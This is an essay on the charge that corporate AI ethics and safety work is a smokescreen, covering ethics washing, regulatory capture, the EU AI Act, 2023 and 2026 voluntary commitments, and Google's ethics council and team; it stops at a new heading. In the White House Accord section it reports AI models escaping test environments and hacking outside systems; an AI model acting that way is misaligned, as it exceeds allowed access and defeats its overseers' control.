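# The charge that "ethical AI" and AI safety are a smokescreen for industry

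## What the charge says and who makes it

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) publish ethical principles, employ researchers to study the harms of their own products and sponsor conferences on fairness. Some also warn the public that the technology could lead to human extinction. Critics call this a smokescreen that makes the companies look responsible, or their products look powerful, while the companies carry on much as they would have anyway. Some critics also say that academics, activists and safety groups help spread these messages, many without knowing whom they serve.

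The people who make this charge agree on little else. Some want far stricter AI laws, while others want almost none. Still others work in AI safety and think companies use the field's reputation to their own advantage.

### Two communities

The AI ethics community consists of researchers and activists concerned with discrimination, surveillance, labour and the power of technology companies. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces it to work on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and science and technology studies, the study of how technology and society shape each other. The community typically focuses on systems already in use, such as an algorithm in American criminal courts that the news organisation ProPublica reported on in 2016. According to Green's *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), the algorithm mislabelled Black defendants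 as future criminals at twice the rate of white defendants.

The AI safety community consists of researchers, funders and campaigners concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, trace it to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could wipe them out. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned the worry into a list of engineering problems, such as how to supervise systems whose work people cannot easily check. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote it, now runs the AI company Anthropic. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, shaped the community's priorities. AI ethics and AI safety have older roots in the ethics of technology and in safety engineering, but *Studying People to Study AI* (2026)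 dates their formal beginnings to the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use.

Ethics researchers complain that worry about improbable catastrophes draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI harms now. The engineering side replies, in Roytburg and Miller's account, that calls for justice or inclusion give a programmer little to implement. Bristow and colleagues trace the quarrel to a disagreement about probability. People who think the risk of uncontrollable AI is negligible tend to hear hype or bad faith in talk about it, while those who think uncontrollable AI is likely see work on bias alone as a distraction from a looming disaster. Some ethics researchers also have grievances because they suffered professionally for raising algorithmic harms, often at the hands of companies that now invest in safety, or at least talk about it.

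Mostly, though, the two communities ignore each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers from both fields and had a language model rate how far each one engaged with the other side, checking 272 of the ratings themselves. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright, but both rates were very low, at 1.48% and 0.34%. Roytburg and Miller, who mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers, found that 83% of collaborations stayed inside one community. However, just over half of the authors with two or more papers in their data had used the vocabulary of both fields. Bristow and colleagues list, among the beliefs the two communities share, that technology companies usually do not take ethics and responsibility seriously.

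The dispute over motives is about ten years old. In 2016 a group of large technology companies founded the Partnership on AI, a body meant to shape good practice in the industry. Statements of principle then multiplied. Green notes that of 36 prominent ones, 2 dated from 2014 and 16 from 2018. In 2018, a year of scandals over Facebook's data and Google's military work, critics began to use the term "ethics washing". Safety became central to the dispute in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. Over 30,000 people signed it, and some ethics researchers attacked it for overlooking harms that the industry was already causing. By autumn 2026 company leaders were calling for a coordinated slowdown, and suspicion of their motives was common enough for the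 blogger Scott Alexander to answer it in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026).

### The words for it

The vocabulary is modeled on "greenwashing". Obradovich, Powers and colleagues (2018), in *Beware corporate 'machinewashing' of AI*, describe how polluting companies around 1970 answered their critics with advertising campaigns posing as friends of the earth. Their term for the AI version, "machinewashing", did not catch on. The usual term is "ethics washing", which Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, credits to a conference talk by Chris Marsden in May 2018. Ethics washing means using the language or institutions of ethics to look responsible and avoid binding constraint. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, named the opposite error, "ethics bashing", which means dismissing ethics altogether because companies misuse the word. Bietti objects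 that moral philosophy is one of the tools people can use to question a company's self-regulation.

Safetywashing means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it does little for safety or mainly improves the product. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) apply the word to gains in capabilities (what a model can do, as distinct from how safely it does it) that researchers pass off as advances in safety. Safetywashing is harder to detect than greenwashing. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *beware safety washing* pointed out that anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, whereas nobody yet knows the correct approach to AI safety. Because of this uncertainty, companies can call a great deal of their work safety, careless critics can call the same work safetywashing, and both claims are equally hard to refute.

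Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or a rule comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use the term only when industry influence has produced a policy outcome against the public interest. They observe that most people who talk about capture in AI mean only the classic version, in which established firms back strict rules such as licensing to keep newcomers out. Current scholarship also counts firms that weaken or block rules, so people who warn of capture may fear either too much regulation or too little.

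All of this can happen without corruption. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how it ordinarily happens: policymakers know they do not understand the technology, so they ask people who do, and those people work for the dominant companies.

### Three groups of accusers

Critical scholars say that ethics talk replaces law. Wagner wrote in 2018 that ethics had become the new "industry self-regulation", meaning rules that an industry writes and enforces, or fails to enforce, itself. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger accused companies of paying for academic work on ethics to stall real regulation. Rodrigo Ochigame, a former student researcher at MIT, made a similar case from the inside in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019). Scholars have since widened their target.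 In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) marked 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common justifications they found were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest forbids it, none of which is ethics talk. Companies may need a smokescreen less when they can oppose regulation openly, though Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture there is.

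Opponents of regulation say that safety talk produces laws that favour large firms. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a column on a conservative site, tells its targets to stop pretending that antitrust law stands in the way of safety when they want to "form a cartel". Wei and colleagues name the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those who have warned of regulatory capture, and they question the sincerity of accusations that seem to suit the accuser's business. The fear extends well beyond opponents of regulation. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but would not leave the rules to Anthropic and OpenAI.

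Dissenters in the safety movement say that companies use its good name, and they object because they think the danger is real. In a 2022 essay, read on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Alexander imagined oil companies and environmentalists as one happy "fossil fuel community" who go to the same parties, and said that AI safety now works like this. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought the company was "gambling with our lives". A month later, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) attacked a federal safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and circulated in Congress. He thought the company seemed content with a compromise that he would have refused.

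### Opposite predictions

If the critical scholars are right, the companies that talk most about ethics should lobby for no law or a weak one. If the opponents of regulation are right, the companies that talk most about safety should lobby for strict rules that their smaller rivals cannot meet. The two groups can hardly both be right about the same company and the same bill. But when the charge is only that there is a smokescreen, no evidence can disprove it, because a believer can take a company's opposition to a bill as confirmation that its principles were a substitute for law, and its support as confirmation that its warnings were a bid for a monopoly.

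Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy specialists in early 2024, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. Their main fear, shared by a majority, was that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Most did not think that companies had already captured American policy. The interviews are weak evidence of what has actually happened, because there were few of them and they were about what might go wrong. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) offers some support from the opposite side of the debate. It argues against a central AI regulator, yet grants that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades.

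Both groups could be right about moderate regulation. Ochigame, in The Intercept, separates three possibilities for a technology: no legal regulation, moderate regulation that requires technical adjustments without much cost to profits, and restrictive regulation that curbs or bans its use. Industry tends to support the first two. Some big firms may even prefer moderate rules to none, because they can more easily pay for compliance specialists. Such a rule could be too mild to restrain a large company and too expensive for a small one. It is therefore not very informative to know that a company "supports regulation" without knowing what the rule requires and who can afford it.

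### Benefit, intention and falsity

Both accusers and defenders tend to conflate three claims: that talk of AI ethics and safety benefits companies, that companies intend it to, and that the concerns are false.

Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her brake pads are worn out. He earns money if she believes him, whether or not the pads are worn. He may have said it for the money, or he may have looked at the pads. Even a crook who says it to every customer will sometimes be right. She has reason to be careful because he profits, but to learn the state of her brakes she needs someone to measure the pads, preferably at a garage that will not get the job.

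The more careful accusers keep to the first claim. Bristow and colleagues report that some ethics researchers want the safety community to admit that talk of existential risk (the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses power over its future) benefits technology companies "regardless of the validity of that concern". On this view, well-meaning academics can advance corporate interests by accident. Ochigame likewise wrote that the corporate effort to shape research succeeded whatever the individuals involved intended, and considered the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork honest in her work on fairness even though Microsoft had commercial reasons to encourage it. Metzinger's stronger accusation includes a motive, so it needs evidence of one.

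Alexander calls the corporate-plot stories "clearly false", but his arguments are stronger against some of the three claims than others. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. This counts heavily against the idea that companies made the worry up, though experts can share a mistake. He also shows that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed. That is good evidence that Amodei was sincere, but a person can hold a belief for years and later benefit from it. Neither argument settles whether companies gain from the warnings today. Alexander separately argues that the warnings would be "incredibly dumb" as corporate plots, which depends on how much they have actually helped and hurt the companies.

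An accuser's motives also don't determine whether the charge is true. By Alexander's account, LeCun, who says he is not worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. He may gain from lighter regulation and still be right about regulatory capture.

Talk of ethics or safety could serve a company by standing in for law, giving it the credibility of an ethics board or an outside evaluator, drawing academics towards convenient questions, passing off product development as safety research, advertising the product's power, or shutting out competitors. To judge any of these claims, one has to know what the company gains, what evidence there is, beyond a plausible motive, that it happened, and what would have happened otherwise. The last is usually the hardest to establish. If a legislature was never going to pass a strict law, a company's voluntary principles did not prevent one, even if the company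 hoped they would.

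## Voluntary principles in place of binding law

Critical scholars who say that companies use ethics to avoid law mean roughly the following sequence. A scandal angers the public, and legislators start to discuss a law. The companies publish a set of principles, often with a software tool or a research grant. They tell legislators that the problem is now under control, and that a law written by people who know less about the technology would do more harm than good. Some legislators believe them, others are glad of a reason to wait, and the result is a weaker law or none at all.

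The early steps are easy to document because scandals and published principles have known dates, but it is much harder to show that a voluntary code changed a legislator's mind.

The 2018 dates that Rodrigo Ochigame listed in The Intercept fit the start of the sequence fairly well. In March, reporters revealed that a political marketing firm had obtained the private data of more than 50 million Facebook users, and that Google was building computer vision software for the Pentagon. Facebook announced a commitment to ethical AI in May, and Google published its "responsible practices" in June. In September, IBM released a tool for finding bias, and its secret work on facial recognition with the New York police became public. Microsoft's dates fit less well, because it published its principles in January, five months before the public learned of its contract with US Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

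Companies had commercial reasons to look ethical. Green points out that Alphabet, which owns Google, and Microsoft both warned investors that products people considered unethical could damage their reputations and finances. Endorsing ethical principles also required little of companies. Green cites a 2019 count of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from around the world, which converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Hardly anyone opposes these principles, and a company could endorse all five without giving up a product because the guidelines generally came with no means of enforcement.

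### Facial recognition

Ochigame's distinction between no regulation, moderate regulation and restrictive regulation fits facial recognition best, because in 2019 all three were in force or under debate in the United States. Most places had no law on the technology, so police could buy any system that a company was willing to sell under its own principles. San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley in California, and Somerville in Massachusetts, banned their own agencies from using it. Microsoft lobbied for moderate regulation, most notably in its home state of Washington, where it backed rules that would require technical adjustments such as tests for bias.

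Under a ban, the company loses the customer, but under a testing rule it keeps the customer and has to show that its software works about equally well on different groups of people. A large company with a team of fairness researchers can probably do that. Some people objected to facial recognition because it misidentified Black women far more often than white men, and others because it let the police track anybody at all. Better software would reduce the misidentification but make the tracking easier. When a company talks about the ethics of facial recognition in terms of "bias" and "fairness", it is addressing the problem it can fix while still selling the software.

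Washington State passed its facial recognition law in March 2020. Public agencies there must publish a report before using the technology, vendors must open their software to independent testing, and police generally need a warrant for continuous surveillance. The bill's sponsor, state senator Joe Nguyen, worked for Microsoft. Civil liberties groups had asked for a moratorium but did not get one. This is about the strongest example the critics have, because a company that talked about ethics wanted a moderate law and got it. The argument continued after the law passed, and in 2021 King County, which contains Seattle and Microsoft's headquarters, banned its own agencies from using the technology. Nobody can say whether the moratorium would have passed if Microsoft had kept quiet, since most American states had no moratorium even without a company like Microsoft based there.

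The Partnership on AI, the industry body, commented on a Californian bill about algorithms that help decide whether to jail people before trial. In its final statement, it acknowledged that many experts thought a risk score alone could never justify detention. Ochigame thought it conceded this easily because none of the major companies in the Partnership sold such algorithms, whereas Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon all had a stake in facial recognition. If he is right, a company's position on a technology it does not sell is poor evidence of its principles.

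### The soft option

In his 2018 essay, the source of the line about ethics as the new industry self-regulation, Ben Wagner blames governments at least as much as companies. A government that cannot or will not regulate can appear to act by supporting an ethics initiative. Wagner worried about what this would do to rights. People can sue a company for violating their legal rights, but they can only complain to it if it breaks its own principles. He also worried about "ethics shopping", in which a company picks the least demanding of the dozens of available frameworks.

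Wagner listed conditions under which he would take corporate ethics seriously. Outsiders should take part early and regularly, and an independent body should have oversight. The company should explain how it reaches decisions and keep to a stable list of standards whose selection it can justify. It should not substitute ethics for human rights, and it should state how its commitments relate to existing law and what happens when the two conflict. These conditions are modest, but the principles Green describes would have failed at least the oversight condition, because neither they nor the boards behind them had the authority to stop a project.

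Metzinger saw industry soften ethics guidelines that he was helping to write. In 2018 the European Commission appointed a 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI to write the guidelines for Europe, and he was one of its few ethicists. He and a colleague were assigned to draft "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. The red lines they proposed included autonomous weapons that kill, the scoring of citizens by the state, and AI systems that people can no longer understand or control.

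Metzinger told the story in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, the month the guidelines came out. The group's chairman, a former president of Nokia, asked him in a friendly way whether the word "non-negotiable" could be removed. Other members, many of them from industry, then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" too. The published guidelines had a passage on "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called the result lukewarm and deliberately vague, though he also thought it the best document of its kind in the world. Around the same time, he told *Times Higher Education* that universities should take the debate "out of the hands of the industry".

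This account comes from one disappointed participant, but it specifies which words changed and who wanted them changed. It is good evidence that companies can weaken a voluntary text when they help to write it. But the guidelines were never going to be binding, so the episode does not show that companies used them to weaken a law.

### Is ethics the problem?

Some critics concluded from episodes like these that ethics was useless, and that people should talk about human rights, justice or political power instead. Bietti thinks these critics make three mistakes. They treat moral philosophy as a communications strategy because companies use it as one. The critics also set it against political organising, as though people had to choose between the two. Finally, they dismiss it as academic talk with no bearing on practical problems.

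One might argue on Bietti's behalf that the critics would struggle to do without ethics, since the case for banning police facial recognition is a moral one about what the state may do to people. This argument doesn't help the companies, and Bietti agrees that ethics washing is on the rise.

A less comfortable reply is that ethicists made their subject easy to misuse. Much of AI ethics has consisted of lists of principles and papers that compare and merge those lists. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin noticed a problem with principles in the 1970s, while serving on an American commission on the protection of people in medical and behavioural research. The commissioners, who had very different backgrounds, usually agreed about what to do in a particular case but began to disagree when they explained their reasons in terms of principle.

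In AI ethics, companies, governments and academics seem to agree on principles, such as that AI should be fair, but disagree about cases, such as whether the police should have facial recognition. An ethicist who started from that case would have to ask who is selling the system, whom the police will watch with it, and whether those people can refuse. The answers will annoy somebody, which makes them less useful for public relations. They are also openly political, so an ethicist who gives them can no longer claim to be a neutral expert. Giving up that claim may be worthwhile, but companies can hire ethicists who would rather keep it.

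In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt, interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, extends the accusation to the public. He condemns ethics washing, which he compares to a clean bill of health from a dishonest doctor, but he thinks that people who condemn AI are often whitewashing themselves. He once saw a note on a station cash register telling staff to smile when they gave change. A species that orders its workers to smile, he says, should not be surprised when it builds chatbots that pretend to commiserate. He includes consumers in this criticism, and thinks that blaming only greedy producers is another way for people to excuse themselves.

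Harcourt may be right about the chatbots, but his point is a weak defence against the charge about law. It concerns who should feel guilty, and a company can be lobbying against a bill even if everyone shares its guilt. People also wanted fast cars and cheap cigarettes, and legislators regulated both without first deciding how much drivers and smokers were to blame.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union is a good test of the claim that voluntary ethics prevents law, because it had voluntary guidelines first and then legislated. In July 2019, three months after the guidelines appeared, Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become president of the Commission, promised legislation on AI. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024, five years after the guidelines, which is not slow by EU standards. The Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide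 turnover for the worst breaches.

The Act also revived one of Metzinger's red lines by prohibiting social scoring. The expert group itself had recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals in June 2019. The Act does not cover autonomous weapons, because it excludes military systems. So the guidelines did not prevent a law, and they may have helped produce one by giving officials a list of concerns. The Act might have been stricter without them, but a critic who argues this would need to name a provision that was dropped because the guidelines seemed to make it unnecessary.

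The plainest attempt to replace law with self-regulation came in November 2023, near the end of negotiations over the EU's AI Act. France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct for general-purpose models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany wanted lighter rules. Birhane and colleagues list Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a Mistral shareholder and adviser, as a case of the revolving door between government and industry.

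The attempt failed, at least formally. The Act obliges developers of general-purpose models to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones to test them for serious risks and report serious incidents. But it leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code of practice. Industry took part in drafting the code, and according to Birhane and colleagues, who rely on earlier reporting, successive drafts diluted it until protections for human rights were optional. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, which makes this code quite different from the principles of 2018. Still, if the account is accurate, the code was weakened in much the same way as Metzinger's red lines.

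In July 2025 more than 40 European chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. The Commission at first refused, but in November 2025 it proposed to postpone the rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Birhane and colleagues say that the Commission "uncritically adopted" industry's call to simplify the Act before it was fully in force. Another reason for the proposed delay was that the technical standards companies would need in order to comply were not ready.

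Industry therefore got some of what it wanted in Europe, mainly by arguing that the rules were burdensome and that Europe was falling behind. A company that had never published an ethical principle could have made the same arguments just as effectively. The critical scholars were right that companies wanted weaker law, but the European record gives much less support to their claim that companies used ethical principles to get it.

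### How companies kept their 2023 promises

The United States seems to fit the critics' account better. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, which were public promises that no law obliged them to keep. In September the administration announced that eight more had joined, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, according to the announcement reproduced on Longterm Wiki. Apple joined the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release, to protect the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, to report what their models could and could not do, and to develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

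The commitments were written to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, but the commitments did not obviously prevent one. Three months after the first companies signed, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, using a wartime production law to make the order binding. The order stood until the 2024 election brought in President Trump, who revoked it in January 2025.

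In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to measure whether the companies had kept their promises. They scored all 16 companies' public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

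These scores measure what companies disclose. A company that guarded its weights well and told nobody would score zero, and companies have honest reasons to keep quiet about security, so the zeros are less damning than they look. They still matter, because a promise that outsiders cannot check gives the public very little, even if the company is keeping it. The researchers recommended that companies making such promises also publish verifiable evidence of how they meet them.

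A high score can also mislead, because a company can publish its tests and still not listen to the people who run them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began to hack outside systems. The scores also don't measure how much the commitments changed what companies do. Several companies already tested their models before release and would have earned marks for continuing.

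Voluntary promises can acquire some legal force by accident. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, which might include those that falsely claim to have kept a promise. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to word them vaguely.

### The White House Accord

The next round of voluntary principles came in 2026, when the danger was harder to dismiss. That year Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and, in some cases, into other organisations' computers. On September 29 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.

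Under the accord described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), companies that train and deploy frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) should monitor what those models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that the monitoring works. A committee of independent board members should receive both reports and see that the company fixes any problems found. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal requirement now, but it leaves open the possibility of eventually turning all this into law. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

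The case very closely matches the sequence critics describe. A run of alarming incidents was followed by a document, and then by a claim that the matter was in hand. Basu reports that David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Here, though, the government itself was avoiding binding law. The president had already pushed back against calls for new safety rules. A few days after the signing, Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) reported on a new task force with 120 days to study the technology's risks and opportunities. Companies do not need to talk a government out of regulation when preventing too much of it is one of the government's own aims. Wagner's complaint about governments that choose ethics as the soft option fits this case better than the idea of a corporate trick.

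Not all the signatories claimed that the accord settled the matter. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start". If the accord has held off a law, it has probably done so by giving Congress an excuse to wait. That effect would be hard to detect, because Congress usually moves slowly anyway.

At first the accord had no dates. On December 3 the White House announced some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

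| Date | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

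These commitments are better than most of the promises of 2018, because an outsider can tell whether a company has hired an auditor. But they are mostly promises to begin, and as Stan points out, nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. A company could comply by signing a contract on December 31. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House said each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet, so a company that tried and failed to arrange a meeting would still have complied. The standards due in January are the companies' own, and the auditor's reports go to the company's own board.

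Self-regulation can be much stronger than this. Ochigame describes a proposal from the hedge fund manager David Siegel to model a body for search and social media companies on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. Brokers fund FINRA, but it can fine them or expel them from the business, and a government agency supervises it. Joichi Ito, who then ran the MIT Media Lab, still told Siegel that he had concerns about self-regulation. By contrast, a company that breaks the accord faces no fine or expulsion. It might anger the president, which could matter if it wants government contracts, but that does not amount to a system of regulation.

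Secrecy can weaken a voluntary arrangement further. An executive order of June 2, 2026 led to a voluntary framework for federal review of frontier models. Three months later the framework was still not public, and ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it. While it remained secret, outsiders could not tell what companies had to do to follow it or whether they were doing so.

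### The Paris Call

France produced a longer document on November 9, at a meeting President Macron hosted. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies among the signatories, while *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine countries, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

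Developers who signed have committed to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is the firmest in the text and goes beyond anything in the accord's published terms. Other promises are weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Under this wording, a company can keep its existing arrangements for outside testing or, if it has none, decide that such testing would be inappropriate.

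The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. The force of this promise depends on what those authorities do, because companies must already obey any strict standards a country has and have nothing to comply with if it has none. The signatories recognise the value of exploring whether a mechanism for cooperation would help with sharing information about serious incidents. Governments commit to offering whistleblowers secure channels, which could matter a great deal if they do it.

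The declaration sets no deadlines and no shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak, while LawZero, the safety organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, supported it. The two groups fear the same catastrophe but evidently disagree about whether a weak promise is better than none.

Unlike the White House, the signatories in Paris did not present self-policing as an alternative to regulation. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) reports that everyone at the meeting agreed on the need for a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework". Companies have been asking for predictable rules for years, and a company can sign that sentence whether it wants a mild law or a strict one. If OpenAI or Microsoft later lobbies against a particular bill, it can say that the bill is unclear.

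## Ethics boards, in-house teams and outside evaluators

AI companies have set up ethics boards, hired staff to look for harms in their products, and invited outsiders to test their models. Such scrutiny makes it harder for a company to break its principles quietly. Critics say many of these boards, teams and evaluators make a company look responsible but cannot change what it does.

An overseer needs four things to constrain a company. It needs access to the models, documents and people that matter, including those the company would rather hide. It also needs pay that does not depend on pleasing the company, the power to delay or stop a product, and the freedom to publish what it finds. A restaurant inspector in New York has all four. The city pays her, she arrives unannounced, her department can close the kitchen, and the restaurant has to post its grade in the window.

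Strength in one of these areas can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, an overseer who cannot stop a product may still embarrass the company by publishing what she has seen, but only if she has seen something damaging.

### Google's nine-day council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council to consider issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

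More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James because of her positions on transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, said he would not serve. Google had said it wanted diverse perspectives, and a company with many conservative users had some reason to include a prominent conservative. Her opponents thought that someone who opposed legal protections for transgender people should not advise a company on fairness. On April 4 Google dissolved the council, saying it could not work as intended in the current environment.

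The quarrel over who should sit on the council drew attention away from how little the council could do. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade point out in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* that its members were unpaid volunteers, they would have met four times a year, and Google's research teams were free to ignore their recommendations. Unpaid members have no salary to lose, but they can't give the job much time, and four meetings a year are too few to learn what a company of about 100,000 people is building. Replacing James would not have solved these problems. Google's employees had no formal role in overseeing AI, but they turned out to have more power over the company than the council would have had.

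### Signs of a serious ethics office

Biddle and his co-authors treat the council as a good illustration of a symbolic ethics office, one that advertises itself as promoting ethical values but does not promote them. They judge companies by behaviour that outsiders can observe, not by intentions, so a symbolic office may be full of sincere people. What makes an office more than symbolic, in their view, is power, which they define using a 1971 theory of organisations. A department has power if it meets three conditions:

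- It helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, for example by influencing which systems the company releases when nobody knows how the public or regulators will react.
- The company cannot easily replace it.
- It is central, meaning that its work connects with that of other departments and that the company's main business would soon suffer without it.

A rough version of this test is to ask what closing the office would disrupt at the company. Google closed its council without disrupting anything. Biddle and colleagues note that other technology companies have advertised ethics offices and then eliminated them without apparent disruption. OpenAI also announced a superalignment team to work out how to control AI much more capable than people, then dissolved it less than a year later.

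Once a company has closed an office, it is too late for the public to learn that the office did not matter. Biddle and colleagues therefore suggest questions that a journalist, auditor or regulator could ask beforehand. Does the office give research teams specific requirements, such as a ban on a data source or use? What do its staff do that nobody else does? How does the company keep other departments from interfering?

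Even a powerful office can fail because it is too small for the company, waives its own rules when a launch date is close, or uses its power to cover up misconduct. A weak office may still do some good. Biddle and colleagues consider an office that only posts flyers about social responsibility, and accept that a researcher might read one and think of a harm she would otherwise have missed. They still call such an office merely performative. This seems to conflict with their own definition, since the flyers would have promoted ethical values a little, but they are right that putting up flyers should not earn a company credit for oversight.

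They think an ethics office is likely to gain power when the company is under pressure from customers and the public, from governments, or from people it needs to keep, such as major investors and scarce engineers. This is awkward for companies that offer ethics offices as an alternative to law, because law is one of the main things that would make anyone inside the company listen to the office.

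### Gebru and Mitchell

Google's Ethical AI team, led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, was a more serious check than the council. Its members were full-time researchers who understood the technology and worked alongside the people building it. In 2020 Gebru and Mitchell wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and others. The paper warned that large language models, which Google was already using in its search engine, took a great deal of energy to train, absorbed prejudice from the web, and produced fluent text that readers could mistake for understanding.

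In November 2020 a manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would agree on a date to leave. She also wrote to an internal mailing list for women and their allies, telling colleagues that their work on the company's diversity programmes was making no difference. At the start of December Google told her that it accepted her resignation, and that it would take effect immediately because parts of that email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she had not resigned and Google fired her.

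Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff in a message that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another researcher at Google, replied publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review. Later that month Reuters reported that Google had told some authors to strike a positive tone about its technology.

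Mitchell reportedly used a script to search her work messages for evidence that Google had mistreated Gebru. Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her in February. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by taking confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about Gebru's firing and about race and gender inequality at Google.

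Google may have had a real security complaint against Mitchell, and any employer may object to a manager who tells colleagues to stop work on a company programme. But the team was weak even in Google's version of events. Gebru and Mitchell had far better access than the council would have had, but Google paid them, they could not stop a product, and managers decided whether they could publish criticism of technology Google was selling. The paper still came out in March 2021, partly because Bender worked for a university and did not need Google's permission.

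Google put a vice president, Marian Croak, in charge of its responsible AI research and said it would double the staff. A larger team could study more products, but its members would still be Google employees.

### What the staff say

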